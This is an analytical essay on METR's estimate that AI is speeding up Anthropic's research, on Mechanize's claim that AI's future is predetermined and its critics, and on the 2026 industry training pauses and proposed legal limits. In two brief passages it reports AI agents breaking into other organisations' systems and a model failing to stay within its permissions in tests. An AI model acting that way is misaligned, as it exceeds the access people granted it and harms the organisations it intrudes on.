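The main measurement, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, combines scores on many tests. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's own version of the index since August 2025. That is faster than the 14 points a year Epoch gives for the industry since late 2024, but far from double.

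METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training compute is only one of the things Anthropic buys. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate of 80 per cent, and outsiders can't examine the data that might settle the disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster.

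Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that users of its best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, and its trial with programmers had already shown how badly people can judge their own speed. But even if the figure were right, it could fit with a doubling overall. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45 per cent unchanged, the whole takes:

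0.55 / 12 + 0.45 = 0.50

The whole job then takes half the original time. Even if the first part took no time at all, the overall speedup would rise only from 2 to 2.2 times. To go much faster, AI would have to take over the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power. Researchers at OpenAI said that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor still came mostly from people, though one credited an agent with important suggestions.

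METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times. Its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's mid-July models could already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even so, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50 per cent.

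A single doubling of the pace of research is not yet an intelligence explosion. If AI doubles the pace once and adds nothing more, four years bring eight years of progress at the old rate. If each year's better models double the pace again, four years bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16, or 30 years of progress. The two cases are identical in the first year, and METR's estimate of the faster pace covers only one year, from October 2025 to October 2026.

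## The claim that AI's future is already fixed, and the attempts to slow it

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do most human work, but some people in the industry think only the date is uncertain. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. They write that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now, which is close to the strict determinism that Bimber called nomological.

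They argue first that people discover the order of inventions rather than choose it. They then claim that people can hold a technology back only if something else does the job nearly as well. Nothing else could match a machine able to replace any worker, so they conclude that companies and countries will build such machines and that those that refuse will fall behind. In their view, a company can only hasten this result or leave it to others.

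The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Engineers who think the outcome is settled may have fewer qualms about working on it, so the founders gain if readers agree. This interest is a reason to check their examples, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Their most thorough critic, Luke Drago, also has a company to promote. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI to act on behalf of individual users.

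### Two inventors at once

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that it was normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. In the spring of 1937 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine.

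These cases show that the inventions didn't depend on one person. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But the cases have the same weakness as Heilbroner's evidence from simultaneous invention, because the inventors shared a market as well as a body of knowledge. Bell and Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. The jet engine is a poor example of inevitable timing. Whittle patented his design in 1930, but the British Air Ministry wasn't interested, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the renewal fee.

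Barnett and colleagues also claim that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. They estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. The hourglass took far longer. It needs little more than sand and blown glass, and craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago. But according to an article in the magazine Asterisk, the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. Earlier hourglasses may have broken without leaving a record, but it is hard to explain the whole gap of about thirteen centuries that way.

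The article describes a "historical tech tree", a chart of more than 1,550 technologies with more than 1,700 links from earlier ones to later ones. (The name comes from the game *Civilization*, in which each discovery unlocks others.) Such a structure limits the order of inventions without fixing it. Suppose that two lines of research have five steps each. Every step needs the one before it, but neither line needs anything from the other. People could then complete the ten steps in

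10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

different orders. A forecaster who knew every link still couldn't tell which line people would finish first. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, gives a practical example. Nothing about computers requires engineers to develop tools for attacking them before tools for defending them, so a society that fears attacks can pay for the defences first.

Many links on the chart also connect a technology to an earlier one that it didn't strictly need. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the turning mechanism of a Colt revolver for a camera that photographed Venus crossing the sun. His device inspired a "photographic gun", which probably influenced Thomas Edison's film camera. But someone could surely have invented film without the revolver. The article concludes that nobody can predict the next big technology by extrapolating from the tree.

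### The Aztecs and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies had irrigated fields, street grids, money, tax officials, hereditary nobles and professional armies. They infer that a society often has only one efficient way to solve a problem. They make the same point about biology, where octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

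Drago answers with the example of the wheel, which Mesoamericans put on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than 60 miles long and almost straight. Historians often attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago objects that people can push a cart or a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs rather than into carts.

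He is only partly right about the llamas. A llama carries 30 kilograms or so, which makes it a poor substitute for an ox, and Inca roads climbed steep slopes by stairs. But people can overlook a useful device for a very long time. Europeans had carts for thousands of years and still seem to have made little use of the wheelbarrow before the Middle Ages. The wheel is therefore good evidence against the claim that isolated societies arrive at the same tools. The similarities Barnett and colleagues list are real, but they chose them, and they left out ocean-going ships, steel and guns, which only the Spanish had.

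Drago also cites a Greek astronomical computer from the second century BC, which nobody matched in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make. These examples show that technical knowledge can disappear. They are weaker evidence against a fixed order, since people did eventually build complex clockwork and make good concrete again.

Other critics argue that small differences between societies add up and make their histories diverge. Chinese printers had movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful there than in Europe because written Chinese has thousands of characters. A soft determinist would expect the same invention to have different effects in the two places. Zimmerman (2026), in *Palladium*, repeats the biologist Jerry Coyne's objection to Kelly's theory of technology, that real evolution depends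 heavily on chance. Zimmerman accepts that technologies build on one another but thinks people give them their purposes.

### Substitutes, and the atomic bomb

Opponents of nuclear power nearly ended the construction of new reactors in the United States. Barnett and colleagues think this was easy because Americans could burn coal and gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether a technology can be stopped, since nothing else is remotely as destructive, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

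Nuclear weapons support the claim that somebody will build a technology with a unique military use, but they are much weaker evidence that restraint fails. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now, although many others could have built it. South Africa made six bombs and then dismantled them. Some of the countries that held back, such as Japan and West Germany, had American protection, which partly substituted for a bomb of their own. But that protection was a political arrangement that governments had made partly to prevent the bomb from spreading.

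Inspectors can control nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make and to hide. The advanced chips used for AI are also hard to make, and only a few companies make them, so governments could in principle track them. But unlike a bomb, a trained model can be copied, so someone who steals the file can run it on other machines.

Three other cases in the essay prove less than they seem to. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from foreigners, and the United States failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In the last two, one country was trying to keep to itself something that others wanted. Those failures show how hard a monopoly is to maintain, but they are little evidence of whether a limit that all the main powers accept would hold. The record on printing is mixed, since printers in the Ottoman Empire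 produced hardly any books in Arabic script until the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg.

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. But they argue that the single generation since cloning became feasible is too short a test, because a cloned child would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Drago replies that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that it offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. This criticism is fair about the essay's treatment of past cases, and the history of supersonic airliners raised the same difficulty. It is less fair about AI, because Barnett and colleagues predict that AI's advantages will be large and quick, so they couldn't explain away a long period of restraint as they do with cloning.

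Drago's best example is renewable energy, because it challenges the assumption that people must accept whatever substitutes already exist. Governments paid for solar panels when they were still too expensive to compete, which created an alternative to coal. He wants developers to do the same with AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He argues that such tools would have more customers, so their makers would learn and improve faster.

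That may work less well for AI than it did for energy. Progress in solar panels doesn't improve coal plants, but a model that gets better at helping a programmer also gets better at doing the job alone. Drago's article also relied on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A simple economic point also supports Barnett and colleagues. A cleaner with better tools can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can turn out a thousand cleaning robots. Even so, customers may still want a person for some work, such as teaching small children, for reasons unrelated to cost.

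### How competition selects technologies

The essay says little about why people can't simply agree to refuse. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had proposed a mechanism in 2015 that he called military-economic adaptationism. Some technologies make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that adopt these technologies conquer the others, outspend them or frighten them into copying. Eventually the technologies spread everywhere, even if nobody likes what they do to daily life.

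This explains how technology could follow a definite course even though people make every decision. For that to happen, rivalry has to be intense, the advantage has to be large and early enough to matter, and the rivals must be unable to make or enforce an agreement. Dafoe thought that determinist accounts work best on a large scale, across many societies and long periods, and that social construction explains more of the detail. The bicycle fits this division, since the choice of tyres did not affect which countries won wars.

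In Japan, military progress slowed when rivalry weakened and sped up when it returned. By the early seventeenth century its rulers had ended a long civil war, and they soon shut out most foreigners. For two centuries they did little to improve their guns. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and navy.

Statistical research summarised by PoliSciData also found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is more evenly spread among states, and that changes in the balance of power come before the changes in adoption. The world has had few major shifts of power, so the pattern rests on few independent cases. If it is real, though, the speed of technical change depends partly on international politics, which people can alter.

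Selection is also slower than the race in AI. In the strict sense it requires losers, and no leading country has yet collapsed because it was too cautious about AI. Companies and governments are hurrying because they *expect* to lose if they don't. Those expectations can be wrong, and a promise that inspectors can check may change them.

Some critics of Mechanize add that a few decisions have enormous effects. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. A nuclear war would have changed the later course of technology, so at least some choices matter. But Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning, and his decision was about using a weapon that states had already built. The stronger the competition, the less likely smaller decisions are to have lasting effects, because rivals soon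 do what one person chose not to do.

### Whether it matters who builds it

Even if somebody will certainly build machines that can replace workers, it doesn't follow that a company changes nothing by building them now. The essay conflates these two claims. It says that readers can only hasten automation or wait for others to do it, then argues that hastening it is good because it could bring medical cures. But if earlier automation can save lives, the people who hasten it make a difference.

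The date also matters if wages collapse. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. People would then have to live on investments, charity or payments from the state. Mechanize has argued that they could, since rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. But a government without such payments in place would need time to arrange them, and every company that speeds up automation reduces the time available.

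How much one company or person matters depends on how quickly others would take their place. Drago notes that Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer by half to recruit a single researcher. The price suggests that employers, at least, consider some people in the field very hard to replace.

Drago calls the position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, and observes that Calvin still preached to convert people. This is less of a contradiction than he suggests, since a gardener who is sure that the tulips will come up may still put them under glass to have them sooner. His moral point is stronger, that a dealer who sells a gun to a murderer is still to blame even if the shop next door would have sold one too.

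### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is what we would expect from Dafoe's mechanism, since a company in a close race has the most to lose by stopping.

Pressure to slow down then grew inside the companies. In July, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Over the summer it also emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, this time for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after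 11-day pause over security concerns*), and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down and gain an extra year or two. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, wrote that the major companies rarely agree on something so critical, but that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its permissions in tests. Epoch AI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not stop work on the series for long.

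The latest step came on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and had dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

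One way to judge these delays is by how far AI would normally advance in the same time. The table uses the fastest recent estimate from the previous section, that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months.

| Delay | Length | Usual growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | 7 per cent |
| OpenAI, August | 2 weeks | 9 per cent |
| Anthropic, from November | 6 weeks | 30 per cent |
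| Amodei's proposal, lower figure | 1 year | 10 times |
| Amodei's proposal, upper figure | 2 years | About 100 times |

The first three delays are much smaller than METR's margin of error for a single model, so nobody could detect them on its graph, though a delay of a year or two would be obvious.

### Who gains from slowing down

Even a short delay could show that a company will put caution ahead of its own interest, if the company loses something by it. It is hard to tell whether these delays did so. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked in September whether the companies wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat. UA.News' Chinese-language report, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks that slowing down suits them. Each more capable model costs far more than the last, and investors can see a path to profit more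 easily if spending rises more slowly. On that view, the companies are following their incentives, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. A broker recommended the shares and an important index added them on the same day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. But Anthropic could afford to wait six weeks, because it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the case for slowing down, and he too has an interest, since his company sells the chips.

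Rivals have kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that collects attacks on Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, an American slowdown of a year or two would erase the lead over China unless China slowed too.

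Governments have so far done little to change this. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither arrangement restricts how fast anyone may develop AI, though the channel might help the two countries trust each other enough to negotiate limits later.

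### A speed limit for machines that build machines

Amodei now wants Congress to pass a law, because voluntary steps don't bind everyone. He proposes that companies assess risks before each new training run, submit models to outside testing and give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The government could also bar companies from training or releasing models above a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

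The most original proposal would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A regulator could extend the wait, and safety work would be partly exempt. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

A fixed wait can make a large difference to an intelligence explosion. Suppose that the next generation of AI takes six months to build, and that each generation halves the time needed for the one after it:

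6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

As in hyperbolic growth, any number of generations fits into a limited time, here a year. Adding three months to every generation gives

9 + 6 + 4.5 + 3.75 + …

This sum has no limit, because every term is more than three months. Ten generations would take just under 12 months without the wait and about 42 months with it. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

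The calculation works only if a regulator can tell where one generation ends and the next begins. A company might improve its models through many small updates, none large enough to trigger the wait. The rule would also have to apply wherever people can build such models, or development would move to a country without it.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable ceiling on how much more capable than people an AI may become. A company would have to demonstrate its safeguards for one level before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests measuring ability with a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate this score differently. The proposal doesn't specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

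If competitors agreed to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law would remove that doubt and protect a cautious company from a less cautious American rival. Critics reply that the leading companies would help write the law and could use it to keep smaller ones out. Amodei says the rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said how close to the frontier a company must be to count.

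### What would settle the argument

The delays of 2026 are consistent both with the claim that AI's future is fixed and with a belief in human agency. Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and deny only that they can forgo it. Someone who believes in human agency can point out that engineers, executives and employees chose to slow down when they could have continued. A pause of eleven days can't show which view is right, and neither could Amodei's year or two, since that would also be a delay.

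A better test would be a binding limit on AI that the United States and China both accepted, verified by inspectors. It would have to last after engineers knew how to exceed it, when a company or an army could gain a great deal by cheating. If such a limit held for ten or twenty years, that would be strong evidence against the Mechanize thesis, which depends on the rewards of AI being too large and too quick to resist. If governments signed one and then broke it as soon as a rival seemed to be getting ahead, that would be strong evidence for Dafoe's mechanism. Failure to agree on any limit would be harder to interpret, because politicians may not believe that the danger is real.

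A smaller test is due in January. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic extended the delay after Google or a Chinese company had clearly overtaken it, that would be far better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.
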